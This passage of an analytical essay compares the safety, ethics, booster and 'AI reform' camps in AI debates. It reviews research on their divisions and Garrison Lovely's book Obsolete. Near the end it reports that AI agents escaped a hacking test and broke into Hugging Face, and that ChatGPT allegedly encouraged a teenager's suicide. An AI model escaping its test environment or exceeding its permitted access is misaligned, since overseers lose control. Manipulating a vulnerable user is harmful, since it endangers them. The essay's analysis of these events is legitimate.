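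The overall share is higher than both of the others because a collaboration across the fields counts against both safety and ethics, but only once in the total. The percentages fit 1,000 collaborations, of which 469 are within safety, 362 are within ethics and 169 cross between them. If the same people had chosen their partners without regard to field, only about 51% of collaborations would have stayed within one field.

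To check that the result wasn't luck, Roytburg and Miller used two null models, artificial networks with no real division. For one, they kept every collaboration but shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the authors. For the other, they kept each author's number of collaborators but changed who those collaborators were. They ran each model 1,000 times and found that chance could not plausibly explain the homophily they measured.

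So the gap is real, but its size is hard to judge for several reasons. The most important is uncertainty about how Roytburg and Miller counted the mixed authors, who make up 51% of the 4,564 people in the network. The 469, 362 and 169 collaborations already add up to 1,000, and under the paper's definition of homophily the three percentages are consistent only if no mixed author is involved. Roytburg and Miller seem either to have left out these authors' collaborations or to have assigned each mixed author to one side. If they left them out, the 83.1% describes fewer than half the authors and excludes everyone who has worked on both subjects.

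The labels are also rough. The safety keywords include "testing" and "validation", and the ethics keywords include "AI in healthcare". A researcher who tests whether an image classifier still works in fog could count as a safety researcher without having any opinion about extinction. Someone with nine papers about bias and one that also mentions guardrails would count as mixed. In a trial on 225 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled by hand, the keywords had a false positive rate of 41.3% for safety and 56% for ethics. The language model was good at removing irrelevant papers, but the keywords still determined which side a paper was assigned to.

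Roytburg and Miller left out people with only one paper, who made up 78% of the authors, because the network would otherwise have been too sparse to analyse. Their results therefore describe established researchers and not newcomers. The exclusion also raised the mixed share from 18.3% to 51%, probably in part because someone with several papers has more chances to match a keyword from each list.

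Roytburg and Miller's other main claim is that safety and ethics depend on a few people to connect them. They looked at the shortest chains of co-authors linking researchers in the two fields, and found that the best-connected 5% of authors were on 88.1% of those chains. Their abstract gives the figure as more than 85% of connections and attributes them to 5% of papers, but the detailed results rank authors.

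Most of this apparent fragility seems to come from the fact that some academics have a great many co-authors, which has little to do with a quarrel between safety and ethics. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels as a null model, the best-connected 5% were still on 86.4% of the chains. In a second null model, which rewired the collaborations, the figure was 77%.

Another of their results counts against treating the ethics camp as a close community. Within five co-authorship steps, 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers were connected, but only 15% of pairs of ethics researchers were, slightly less than the 16.9% for pairs with one researcher from each field. There is still some separation between the fields, since they would expect 21.5% of the mixed pairs to be connected if the labels were random.

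Researchers with different specialities also often don't write papers together. A useful comparison would be the homophily of two neighbouring fields whose researchers have no quarrel, such as speech recognition and computer vision. If it were also around 83%, the gap between safety and ethics would look like ordinary specialization. Without that comparison, the study supports the claim that safety and ethics researchers mostly work apart, but not that they are hostile to each other or disagree.

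### What optimists and pessimists disagree about

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026; version dated 29 September 2026) studies disagreement directly by analysing interviews from the Lex Fridman Podcast, whose guests include AI researchers and technology executives. The interviews date from April 2018 to March 2026. Boosters are among those interviewed, but the paper classifies conclusions as optimistic, pessimistic or neutral, not by camp.

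Two language models separately summarized what each guest said about the risks of AI and broke it down into conclusions and the premises behind them. A third model compared the results and made the final decision. The models labelled each premise as a current or past fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value judgement. They also added premises that an argument needed but the speaker had left unstated.

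The models then compared optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones. On existential risk there were 9,182 pairs from different speakers, and the conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of them. For these pairs, the models searched for root disagreements, which don't depend on any other disagreement between the two speakers.

One of their examples compares LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks catastrophe is almost certain. LeCun argued that the dangers are overstated. He expects everyone to have an AI assistant that blocks manipulation by other AI systems, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also expects breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Yampolskiy compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argued that such control would require the most complex software ever written to have no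 bugs for a hundred years or more, even as it modified itself.

According to Koçak and colleagues, both men consider extinction unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology. They have three root disagreements:

- whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up (a forecast)
- whether many well-behaved AI systems could contain a failure so that people recover from it (a claim about causes)
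- whether the long history of people finding countermeasures to new technologies applies to a danger that allows no second chance (a question of fact)

Four other disagreements depend on the forecast and would go away if somebody could show that progress will be gradual. LeCun and Yampolskiy, however, would still disagree about whether people could recover from a failure.

The same pattern appears across all the interviews. The "expected" columns show how the root disagreements would be distributed if they occurred in proportion to the kinds of premises people used.

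| Kind of disagreement | Existential risk | Expected | Jobs | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40.1% | 28.6% | 37.8% | 29.0% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% | 47.8% | 18.9% |
| Facts | 19.0% | 38.6% | 7.5% | 33.8% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% | 6.7% | 15.8% |

About two-thirds of the root disagreements over existential risk are therefore about causes or forecasts. Pessimists mostly describe a system whose goals have no place for humans, or technology that outpaces oversight. Optimists mostly answer that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence, or that a designed machine would lack the drives that evolution gave us. Within each topic, both sides relied on a similar mix of premises, so the evidence doesn't suggest that one side argues from facts and the other from feelings.

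This is encouraging, because people can in principle settle a disagreement about causes with research and update a forecast as events unfold. But the disagreement about recovery is also about causes, and people would get only one test of it, which is the problem MIRI raises. Some of these disagreements may therefore last as long as a disagreement about values would.

Values may also matter more than the table suggests. Speakers often leave their values unstated, and the models inferred 42.5% of the value judgements in the data. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had minor reservations about only four. This suggests that the extraction was reliable, but the percentages also depend on how the models classified the disagreements.

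Value judgements also made up a larger share of disagreements about relationships with AI companions, a third compared with an expected quarter, though the sample was too small for the difference to be statistically significant. For example, Eugenia Kuyda argued that conversational AI can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman didn't dispute her measurements, but he considered real human contact better in itself.

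A larger problem with counting camps is that people can be optimistic about existential risk for very different reasons. A member of the ethics camp who thinks extinction talk is hype would count as an optimist, alongside a booster who expects a golden age. The finding that values play a small part therefore applies to the dispute between people who fear extinction and people who don't, but it may not apply to the dispute between the safety and ethics camps. Bristow and colleagues think values matter there, because the safety camp tends to focus on the greatest number of people, including future generations, while the ethics camp gives priority to those who are worst off now.

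Fridman chose his podcast guests and questions, so the interviews aren't a random sample of expert opinion either. They also ended before the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, so they can't show whether it changed anyone's causal story.

### Surveys and structured arguments

Field (2025) surveyed AI experts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Yampolskiy's is 99%, while LeCun's is effectively zero.

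Field's respondents formed two groups, which *The Economics of p(doom)* summarizes as people who see AI as a controllable tool and people who see it as an uncontrollable agent. He also found that many experts highly skilled in machine learning had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety, and that those who knew least about these ideas were also the least concerned.

The survey can't show that ignorance causes the lack of concern, though members of the safety camp may take it to mean that their critics haven't done the reading, and that could be true of some. People who find an idea implausible have less reason to study it, and people who are already worried are more likely to learn the vocabulary. Similarly, people who know a lot of astrological terms are probably more likely to believe in astrology. A more informative test would be to teach the arguments to a random half of a group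 of sceptics and see whether they become more worried than the other half. LeCun, at least, has heard the case and rejected it, since he has debated Bengio and Tegmark in public.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried something closer to that experiment. It ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to find out exactly why they disagree. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the project's 22 participants, a mix of generalist forecasters and experts in the subject, who disagreed about how much danger AI poses to humanity over the next century.

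The project took place in April and May 2023, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's full report. It followed a 2022 tournament that found large disagreements between subject experts and generalist forecasters about threats to humanity. The institute wanted to know whether the two groups would agree more if they spent longer considering each other's arguments.

Koçak and colleagues say that an adversarial collaboration between opponents in the AI-risk debate produced little convergence, and that it traced the disagreement to causal models and forecasts more than to moral conflict, as their own study did. Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) later published the collaboration as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* in *Risk Analysis*. The agreement between the two studies is useful because their methods are so different. A language model reading a transcript could miss an unstated value,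 but opponents who question each other for weeks have more chance to bring it out.

Some of the disagreement also seems to be about timing. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that even some of the sceptics in the institute's research saw a real chance of a catastrophe within the next 1,000 years. But someone who expects trouble in several hundred years has little reason to support a ban today, so disagreeing about when the danger will arrive can divide people on policy as sharply as disagreeing about whether it exists.

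The institute chose only twenty-two people, and it chose them because they disagreed about risk. Like Field's survey, the project provides evidence about the division between people who are worried about catastrophe and people who aren't. Neither shows whether the unworried are boosters, members of the ethics camp or people with no strong feelings about AI.

### What would count as three camps

The measurements support two separate divisions. Safety and ethics researchers mostly write papers with their own colleagues, and people who fear losing control of AI have different expectations from people who don't. Getting three camps from either division requires a further assumption, that the people who don't fear losing control are split between boosters and the ethics camp. That is almost certainly true of the most prominent people, since Andreessen and Gebru disagree about markets, regulation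 and who should benefit from technology. But nobody seems to have measured whether the same split exists among the much larger number of less prominent researchers, executives and officials.

To test this properly, researchers would need to ask a large sample of these people how soon they expect AGI, how likely they think extinction is, how much they worry about corporate power and which policies they support. They could then see whether the answers formed clusters, without deciding in advance how many to look for. Three clusters would support Lovely's map, while an even spread would support Bristow and colleagues.

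Such a survey would also show how many people expect very powerful AI but worry mainly about who will control it. Lovely thinks this combination of views deserves its own name.

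## AI reform: the case for governance as the main lever

AI reform combines the safety camp's belief that AI could become extremely powerful with the ethics camp's belief that the companies in charge of it are the main problem. Lovely's "reform" is unrelated to Aaronson's "Reform" branch of AI safety and to the "reformers" on Schneier and Sanders's map, who are the ethics camp.

### How the idea developed

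Lovely wrote in 2024 that the real divide was between making AI more profitable and making it "more human", but he didn't explain how to do the second. Some of his later argument was already in that piece, though. He compared the period to the drafting of a constitution for a powerful new country, and complained that "unelected techno-capitalists" were doing the drafting. When friends on the left told him that capitalism was the real misaligned superintelligence, he answered that this wasn't exactly reassuring.

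Over the nearly three years Lovely spent on *Obsolete* (Lovely, 2026), its subject moved from superintelligence towards work, and its intended audience grew. A bookseller's early listing has the subtitle "Power, Profit, and the Race for Machine Superintelligence" and ends with the question of what the left should do. The published subtitle is about a race "to Replace Us", and the last chapter is about what "the rest of us" should do.

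Lovely also changed his mind about the remedy. In *“Sam Altman Would Hate It.” My Book Obsolete is Available for Preorder* (Lovely, 2026), he recalls looking for proposals, such as building a "pause button", that wouldn't make him seem naive. He eventually decided that stopping was the only adequate answer to machines that can fully replace human labour, and that he had been avoiding that conclusion to be taken seriously.

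### The argument in steps

Put in order, the case for AI reform goes roughly like this:

1. Deep learning is very powerful and still improving.
2. Competition and concentrated ownership direct it towards replacing workers.
3. The same pressures produce the harms people suffer now and could produce a catastrophe.
4. No purely technical solution can remove those pressures, so governance is the essential lever.

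Today's AI is built with deep learning, which trains layered neural networks on large amounts of data. *In Defense of "Artificial Intelligence"* (Lovely, 2026), an excerpt from the book's first chapter, focuses on what these systems can do and how quickly that is changing, and sets aside whether they really think.

Bender says that "AI" has never named a coherent set of technologies. Lovely answers that since about 2012, progress in nearly every part of the field has come from one method, using more data, more computing power and better algorithms. He seems to be right that the field is now more unified, though a shared method doesn't make every product sold as AI equally capable.

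Lovely acknowledges that progress is expensive, citing the philosopher Toby Ord's observation that halving a model's error took a million times more computing power in OpenAI's 2020 research on scaling. Developers have multiplied the computing power used to train leading models by 4.5 each year since 2012, for a total increase of more than a hundred million times. If Ord's figure held throughout, a hundred-million-fold increase would have cut the error by only about 60%. Lovely also credits better training methods for progress, and says that larger models often gain new abilities suddenly, including some that nobody trained them for. The expense supports his argument about ownership, since few organizations can afford to keep scaling up.

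Some of Lovely's evidence is weaker. In the preorder announcement, he writes that deep learning now does year-long engineering projects in an hour. According to Chan and colleagues, the research tasks that AI can complete take experts hours to days, so Lovely is probably generalizing from a striking case.

The most distinctive part of the argument is that Lovely traces both present harms and catastrophe to competitive pressure, concentrated power and a lack of accountability. He compares a chatbot that encourages a teenager's suicide with a hypothetical superintelligence that escapes human control. In both cases, he writes, organizations are racing to release systems they don't really understand.

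### The Obsoleting Project

Lovely thinks the term "AGI" makes people ask what a machine would be like when they should ask what it would do. He calls the industry's goal the Obsoleting Machine, a machine that produces labour, and he calls the effort to build it the Obsoleting Project. For centuries, owners have been replacing some labour with capital such as tractors, but they have always needed people for the rest.

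The Obsoleting Machine doesn't exist yet. Lovely compares today's best models to a consultant you can hire only once, who reads previous consultants' notes, does a limited amount of work and leaves. An Obsoleting Machine would stay on the team indefinitely and do the whole job. People would keep their livelihoods only where customers preferred a human or the law protected the job.

He stresses that there can be a vast difference between automating 99.9% of a process and automating all of it. Suppose an employer pays a bookkeeper $60,000 a year. Software that saves a tenth of her time is worth up to about $6,000 a year to the employer, while software that replaces her is worth up to $60,000. The software company therefore has a financial incentive to automate her whole job, even if nobody there wishes her harm.

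Jacobin's reviewer admits that saying a tiny group is trying to make everyone obsolete may sound tendentious or even paranoid, but notes that the companies have been candid about their ambition to do away with human labour. Lovely's main evidence is the economic definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter.

That definition describes what the machine could do, which doesn't quite prove the intention. A hospital with such a machine might treat more patients with the same staff. "Project" also suggests a common plan, but the companies are competing with each other. Lovely grants that some participants doubt it can be done, and he expects the industry's leaders to say that AI will assist workers or that people will find new jobs. His case is stronger when he argues from what employers would have reason to do once the machine was cheaper than a person. He calls the Project an "inequality engine" because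 the owners of the machines would gain what the workers lost.

Lovely also writes that whether such a machine is possible matters far more than whether it takes years or decades. That may be true if you are only deciding whether to object to the Project. But timing matters a great deal for policy, since a country could rewrite its tax and labour laws in thirty years but probably not in three.

### The Alignment Polycrisis

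Lovely argues that the usual idea of the alignment problem leaves out much of what could go wrong. He replaces it with the Alignment Polycrisis, which has four layers. The examples in this table are not his.

| Layer | What has to go right | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | The machine does what its makers want | An agent taking a test breaks into another company's computers |
| Normative | Its makers want the right things | A lender's program finds the people most desperate for a loan and overcharges them, as the lender intended |
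| Economic | Competing companies take enough care | A company skips safety tests because a rival is about to launch |
| Geopolitical | Governments don't push each other to hurry | Two countries drop their safety rules, each for fear that the other will |

On the economic layer, Lovely predicts that unregulated companies will do as much alignment work as helps them compete. They will do some, since customers want software that follows instructions, but it may be much less than everyone else needs.

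Suppose a month of extra testing would cost a company $50 million in lost sales and remove a 1% chance of an accident that does $20 billion of damage. The testing would prevent $200 million in expected damage (1% of $20 billion), so it is well worth doing. But if the company expects to pay for only a tenth of any damage, the testing would save it only $20 million, so the company does better by skipping it. A law that made the company pay for all the damage would reverse that decision without any advance in alignment research.

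Governments race each other in a similar way. If one speeds up because it expects its rival to, the rival sees this and concludes that it was right to worry. Lovely calls this race "self-fulfilling" and says people often invoke foreign enemies cynically.

None of the four problems is new. Bristow and colleagues had already asked whose goals an aligned system should follow, and MIRI complains that careless companies will carry on when careful ones stop. Lovely's contribution is to treat the four as parts of one problem. This is useful because it shows how someone could do excellent work on one of them while the others got worse.

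But the list of layers doesn't show where to start. An international agreement might relieve some of the pressure on companies. A technical advance could also help if it made the safest system the one customers preferred, because competition would then spread it. Lovely's own description of the economic layer seems to allow for this.

### Whether alignment is necessary

Lovely claims that a "solution" (his quotation marks) to alignment is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for dealing with the Obsoleting Project. The two parts need separate tests, because someone could accept one and reject the other.

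Alignment is unnecessary only if there is a way to succeed without it. The obvious way is to stop building AI that would need to be aligned. MIRI's proposed ban relies on the same reasoning, but it would end once someone knew how to align a superintelligence, so MIRI still considers alignment necessary for building one safely.

Lovely's claim depends on how long a halt can last, because a halt would make alignment unnecessary only while it was in force. If chips and algorithms keep improving, a project that requires a giant data centre today may later require only a small one, and inspectors would have many more buildings to watch.

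It also matters which systems he means. Reformers want to keep using deep learning for other purposes, and those systems must also work acceptably. A court can punish a company whose chatbot encourages a teenager's suicide, but unless someone works out how to make the chatbot stop, the only option is to withdraw it.

Some people in AI safety think it is too early to plan for a world without a solution to alignment. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the problem solvable but says far fewer people are working on it than outsiders assume. If that is right, much of the value of a halt would come from the alignment research that people did during it.

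*Why solving alignment is likely a category mistake*, another post on the forum, questions whether a solution is the right goal, and compares solving alignment to writing a single paper that solves geopolitical stability. On this view, alignment needs constant maintenance, as peace does, so nobody could ever announce that MIRI's condition for lifting a ban had been met. One commenter thought a solution might be possible in principle, but was 70% confident that AI companies are wrong to treat alignment as purely a machine learning problem. That would support Lovely's view that the usual approach is too narrow, though the commenter was worried about neglected philosophy, which regulators can't supply either.

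### Whether alignment is sufficient

Successful alignment isn't sufficient for a good outcome. If a company built a machine that did exactly what its owner asked, and the owner had it do the work of every clerk and programmer in the country, millions of people would lose their wages and bargaining power. Lovely writes in *My Book Obsolete is Available Now!* (2026) that the default path leads to dystopia or doom, "depending on whether Silicon Valley's machines do as they're told".

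An obedient AI would also obey criminals. *Alignment is not all you need*, a post on LessWrong, says that anyone who has spent time in AI safety will be familiar with dividing AI risks into malfunctions, misuse and other kinds. It describes a common view that existing measures, such as those that stop bioterrorists today, can handle most misuse. Many of those measures are forms of governance, so this part of Lovely's claim shouldn't be controversial in the safety camp.

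A defender of alignment could reply that a properly aligned machine would also want the right things, and would refuse to impoverish people or help a terrorist. If "alignment" means all that, it is nearly sufficient by definition, but companies would still have to use it. Lovely has said he hopes his book will do for AI what *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 attack on the car industry, did for consumer safety. Nader complained that carmakers were not installing safety features they already knew how to make. AI companies might likewise not use an alignment method that was slow or expensive.

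Cars also show the limits of the comparison, because a law requiring seat belts would have been no use before anybody had invented one.

Lovely has good reason to say that alignment isn't sufficient, but his claim that it isn't necessary holds only as long as people can avoid building AGI. Even if both claims are true, it doesn't follow that governance matters more. Smoking is neither necessary nor sufficient for lung cancer, since some non-smokers get the disease and most smokers don't, but quitting is still one of the best ways to avoid it. Governance isn't sufficient either if inspectors can't tell a safe system from a dangerous one.

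To argue that governance is the main lever, Lovely needs to show that extra effort there would do more good than extra effort on research. His best argument is probably that companies already have a commercial reason to pay for some alignment research, but much less reason to pay for rules that restrain them. Work on rules is therefore more likely to go undone, though this doesn't improve the rules' chances of success.

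### How much of this is new

Lovely presents AI reform as a break from "AI safety's narrow focus on technical solutions". This fits much of the safety camp poorly in 2026, given MIRI's proposed ban and the Future of Life Institute's calls for regulation. The institute lists policy among its main activities, and its recent projects include a "Pro-Human AI Declaration". Lovely was the guest on its podcast episode *The Trillion-Dollar AI Race to Replace Us (with Garrison Lovely)*, published on 13 October, and its president and executive director both endorsed the book.

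Lovely sometimes says "classic" AI safety, which makes the contrast fairer, since MIRI spent two decades on technical work. He could also reply that wanting regulation isn't enough. A government could license every frontier developer and test every model for disobedience, and still do nothing to stop a few companies from replacing most workers. Reformers would consider that a failure, but a safety campaigner who cared only about extinction might call it a success.

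Ethics scholars complain instead that they made the argument about power years ago. Gebru and her co-authors warned in 2023 that AI was concentrating power in a few hands. Dai's *The Artificiality of Alignment* criticized public debate for confusing speculative dangers with real present-day harms. *Who serves whom?*, ICWA's review of Doctorow's book, quotes him as saying that "the power relationships of the people who use the device" matter more than the device's technical characteristics.

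The complaint is historically fair, since Lovely drew on this tradition and interviewed Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit AI systems. He adds the premise that the technology works. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* shows why he might think the left needs to hear this. It quotes Doctorow describing AI as "just a word guessing program" and cites similar claims in several left-wing magazines.

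The case for governance may not need Lovely's premise. An algorithm can set cruel schedules for warehouse workers without being very intelligent, and those schedules are reason enough to regulate it. The premise matters more for the demand for a worldwide halt, which would have little point if the technology were about to fail anyway.

People can also support the same campaign while disagreeing about its premise. In *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, Merchant (2026) flatly denies that AI will exterminate humanity. He wrote after an Anthropic employee, Jacob Coxon, resigned and publicly warned of extinction. Merchant thinks such warnings may still help the movement against big technology companies, because the companies' actual conduct is bad enough. Such an alliance could work for some time, but its members might disagree about when they had won.

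### One cause, several remedies

Even if present harms and future catastrophes have the same cause, they may need different remedies. Burning petrol in cars, for example, causes both smog and global warming. Catalytic converters greatly cut smog but do almost nothing to reduce carbon dioxide.

Similarly, liability could make companies test their chatbots more carefully, but it can't do much about an accident so large that the company would go bankrupt long before paying for it. To prevent that kind of accident, governments need inspections and limits that apply before anyone builds the system. Lovely can reply that some measures act directly on the shared cause. A rule that slowed every company at once, for example, would give each more time to test chatbots for teenagers and to look for signs of dangerous behaviour in stronger models.

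The causes may not be completely shared either. MIRI's worry about instilling goals would apply even to a publicly owned laboratory with no competitors, though the laboratory would have more time to work on the problem. Spreading power more widely could also make some dangers worse. In *Who Owns the Machines?*, Duncan (2026) worries about cheap AI-powered hacking of fragile infrastructure rather than rogue superintelligence. Wider access to powerful models would let more people attempt such attacks.

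In a part of his essay called "Techno-feudalism by statute", Duncan also worries that a handful of companies will use public fear to lock everyone else out of the technology. This is a serious objection to governance as the main lever, because a badly written law could strengthen the companies that reformers want to restrain.

Cecile (2026), in *AI sucks. Hating it is not enough*, doubts that governance will achieve much. She is a programmer and accepts that something very real is coming. She argues that nobody can uninvent AI or boycott it out of existence, and that "we can barely *regulate* it in any way that matters".

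Lovely's answer is partly historical. He says his research on the Nuclear Freeze movement, which he credits with getting President Reagan to reverse his position on arms control, convinced him that stopping was ambitious but achievable. One success shows that governments can change course on a dangerous technology, but it's weaker evidence about AI. In the 1980s, a few governments controlled nearly all the nuclear weapons and didn't sell them commercially, whereas companies sell AI to customers by subscription.

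An answer to Duncan would have to come from the details of the laws. According to its publisher, OR Books, Lovely's book offers a plan for deciding the technology's future democratically. The one-page statement on the AI Reform website mentions no particular law, regulator or form of ownership. Someone who agreed with all of it could support either strict licensing or breaking up the largest companies, and these policies might have opposite effects on how concentrated the industry is.

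### Better AI and stopping

The slogan on the AI Reform website is "A better world is possible, and so is better AI." This seems at first to conflict with Lovely's view that the only adequate response to the Obsoleting Project is to stop, and with the final chapters of his book, which lead towards the demand for a freeze.

His two demands are consistent if they concern different things. He wants to stop the attempt to build machines that replace human labour in general, and to use deep learning for purposes such as science. His favourite example is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. He explicitly disagrees with people on the left and right who would "press stop" on all AI, though he sympathizes with their disgust.

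AlphaFold is a convenient example because it does one job. Training it also took a small fraction of the computing power used to train a frontier language model, so a limit on the largest training runs would not have affected it. A general model that reads scientific papers, writes code and plans experiments is a harder case, because it might help cure a disease and also replace the researchers who would have worked on the cure.

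Lovely's own account of deep learning makes the line harder to draw. If the same method drives progress nearly everywhere, and larger models gain abilities nobody trained them for, a company may not know in advance which kind of machine it is building. A regulator could limit how general or autonomous a system may be, but would need reliable tests to enforce those limits. The reformers' own policy would therefore require some of the technical work they regard as insufficient.

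A political campaign may also find it hard to call for both better AI and a halt to AI. People who can't stand AI may join to stop it, then leave when the campaign's leaders praise AlphaFold. The promise of better AI might attract scientists and patients who would never support a halt.

### How reviewers received the book

*Obsolete* has won praise across political lines. Lovely lists admirers in the business press and on the populist left, the centre-left and the populist right. He chose which reviews to advertise, so his list shows the breadth of the book's appeal but not how many critics disliked it.

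In his Jacobin review of *Obsolete*, Christopher Webb writes that Lovely treats obsolescence as a problem of political economy. Webb opens with a software engineer whose colleagues keep asking why he doesn't just give a hard problem to Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The engineer doesn't mind getting the solution, but he minds that they no longer see him as an authority. Webb notes that Lovely looks at the subject from above, while other recent authors have taken the workers' point of view. That could be a weakness, since Lovely wants workers to organize and the engineer's complaint is about respect as much as ownership or pay. Webb still credits Lovely with "some sensible ideas", according to the book's website.

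Marina Bolotnikova of Vox, also quoted on the website, says Lovely "transcends the warring tribes" that make AI's problems hard to see clearly. Her interview with him is headlined "The people who fear AI are wasting time fighting each other", which is close to what he wrote in 2024. This suggests that some readers value the book more for reconciling two existing camps than for founding another.

In Compact, a magazine that Lovely places on the populist right, the Princeton political scientist Gregory Conti called *Obsolete* the most important book in the world right now. In *The AI Apocalypse Is Already Here*, Conti (2026) wrote that Americans' attitudes to AI mostly range "from ambivalence to horror". In the Commonplace podcast episode *Is the AI Apocalypse Already Here?*, he discussed options from banning technology in classrooms to shutting AI down. Someone who thinks AI is ruining education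 has little reason to want a better-governed version of it in schools, so Conti's enthusiasm for Lovely's diagnosis may not extend to "better AI".

The Financial Times review, which Lovely reposted in full, praises the book for challenging complacency. But the reviewer also thinks that if AGI came to surpass all human intelligence, the impact would be existential even under "some sort of social control". If so, democratic ownership of AGI wouldn't be sufficient, and the case for stopping would be stronger than the case for reform.

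The clearest criticism came before publication, in a short article for the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University. It casts Lovely and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as prophets on opposite sides of a misleading choice between humans and machines. The writer argues that "we are still driving the story", because AI is already in wide use and its meaning will depend on the uses humans design.

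Lovely also thinks that people decide what AI is for, so the disagreement is smaller than it seems. He objects that a few people are deciding for everyone else, which the Hoover article's use of "we" obscures. But the article raises a fair doubt about the book's title. Many people already use AI to do their jobs better, and campaigners against obsolescence have to persuade them that the tool they like is a step towards replacing them.

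## How AI reform differs from the three camps and from other governance-first positions

Lovely complains in *Help me launch Obsolete* that AI's doomsayers and critics are stuck arguing about how useful today's systems are. People also disagree about several other questions, and reformers side with different camps on different ones. The table gives each position's typical answers, though individual members often disagree with them.

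| Question | Safety | Ethics | Boosters | AI reform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How capable will AI become? | More capable than people, perhaps soon | Many doubt that AGI is coming | Capable enough to solve most material problems | Possibly able to replace human labour in general |
| What is the main harm? | Extinction or permanent loss of control | Discrimination, exploitation and surveillance | Lives and growth lost to delay | Lost livelihoods and bargaining power, and possibly catastrophe |
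| What causes it? | Nobody can reliably give AI the right goals | A few companies hold power over everyone else | Regulators and the public overreact | Competition, concentrated power and a lack of accountability |
| Which lever matters most? | Alignment research, or limits on development | Accountability, and a right to refuse | Markets and faster building | Governance |
| Who should decide? | Governments acting together, with expert advice | The communities affected | Entrepreneurs and their customers | The public |

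Reformers and the safety camp differ most clearly on who ends up with power if things go wrong. As Oldenburg and Papyshev read MIRI, whoever controls a superintelligence gains a brief advantage, but in the long run the machines hold the power. Lovely worries at least as much about machines that stay obedient, because their owners would keep the power.

The two positions are closer on who should decide than the table suggests. In *OpenAI's Warning Shot Taught Us Something We Should Already Know*, Lovely (2026) writes that nobody should pursue universal labour-replacing machines without "strong public buy-in and a scientific consensus on safety". The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement set almost the same two conditions, but for superintelligence. A machine that did every job about as well as an average worker, for less money, would fall under Lovely's rule but not the institute's, which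 concerns AI that outperforms all humans.

Reformers and the ethics camp both want to take decisions away from the companies, but might give them to different people. Lovely says "we should all get a say", which suggests some kind of vote. DAIR wants the people affected by a system to be able to refuse it. The two approaches could conflict if most of a city voted for facial recognition but the neighbourhood where the police planned to use it objected.

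Boosters tend to see such interference as the danger. In Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*, David Sacks said he feared that a "moral panic" would lead America to overreact and hand the technology to China. He also pointed out that the economy had added about 172,000 jobs in May 2026, despite predictions of a job apocalypse. That is fair evidence that mass unemployment hadn't begun, but it has little bearing on the reformers' main worry, which is a machine that doesn't exist yet.

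### A lawsuit over a teenager's death

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. Arshad (2025), in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*, reports that they allege ChatGPT carried on harmful conversations with him for months and helped him write a suicide note. Their lawyers said they would prove that OpenAI had rushed the chatbot to market to make billions. According to The Decoder's *How ChatGPT became a confidant and guided a teenager*, the complaint also alleges that ChatGPT used emotionally charged language, was always available and drew on its memory feature to build intimacy. These are one side's claims, but they are specific enough to compare how each camp would explain them.

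Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave The Guardian a safety camp explanation. He said that driving teenagers to suicide was "not a behaviour the creators wanted", and that the case showed "the seed of a problem" that would become catastrophic if AI grew smarter. In his view, OpenAI had failed to control what its product did, and companies will have the same difficulty with much more powerful systems.

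From the ethics camp, Muldowney and Bender (2025), in *Are We Supposed to Celebrate Lethal Technology?*, blame OpenAI's design choices and want the company to bear full responsibility for the harm. They object to a company statement about how "the world adapts to this new technology" because it makes chatbots sound like a natural phenomenon. They also criticize OpenAI's claim that its newer model gave "non-ideal" responses in mental health emergencies 25% less often. Without the starting rate, nobody can tell whether bad responses fell from 40 per thousand to 30 or from 4 to 3.

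These explanations fit different parts of the complaint. OpenAI said it had trained its models since 2023 not to give instructions for self-harm. If ChatGPT still helped a boy plan his death, it did something its makers had tried to prevent, which supports Soares's explanation. But a company chooses whether a chatbot has a memory and an affectionate manner. OpenAI may well have wanted people to feel attached to ChatGPT without wanting any of them to be harmed.

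The boosters' view here is an inference from their general arguments. Andreessen would probably warn that restricting chatbots could also harm people who get help from them, which is possible but would need evidence. He might add that customers will abandon a harmful product. That argument seems weak here, because a lonely teenager may like the product that is hurting him, and his parents may find out too late. A booster could still consistently support the lawsuit, since compensating a family for a proven harm doesn't require a regulator to approve chatbots in advance.

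Lovely has used the general example of a chatbot that encourages a teenager's suicide, which suggests what he would say about Raine. He would presumably agree with Soares that OpenAI didn't understand its system well enough, and with Muldowney and Bender that it chose to sell the system anyway. He would blame the race between companies for that choice. The lawyers' claim about a rushed launch would support him if they can prove it.

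Muldowney and Bender also describe a case that fits the reform argument better in one respect, because an attempt to replace workers led directly to harm. When helpline workers at NEDA, an eating disorder charity, formed a union, the charity laid them off and tried to replace them with a poorly tested chatbot called Tessa, which then gave users tips for losing weight. But NEDA was not a giant company racing to build AGI, so an employer can evidently do this kind of damage without much power over the technology.

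### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents escaped from a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the agents were running with reduced safeguards and that their actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

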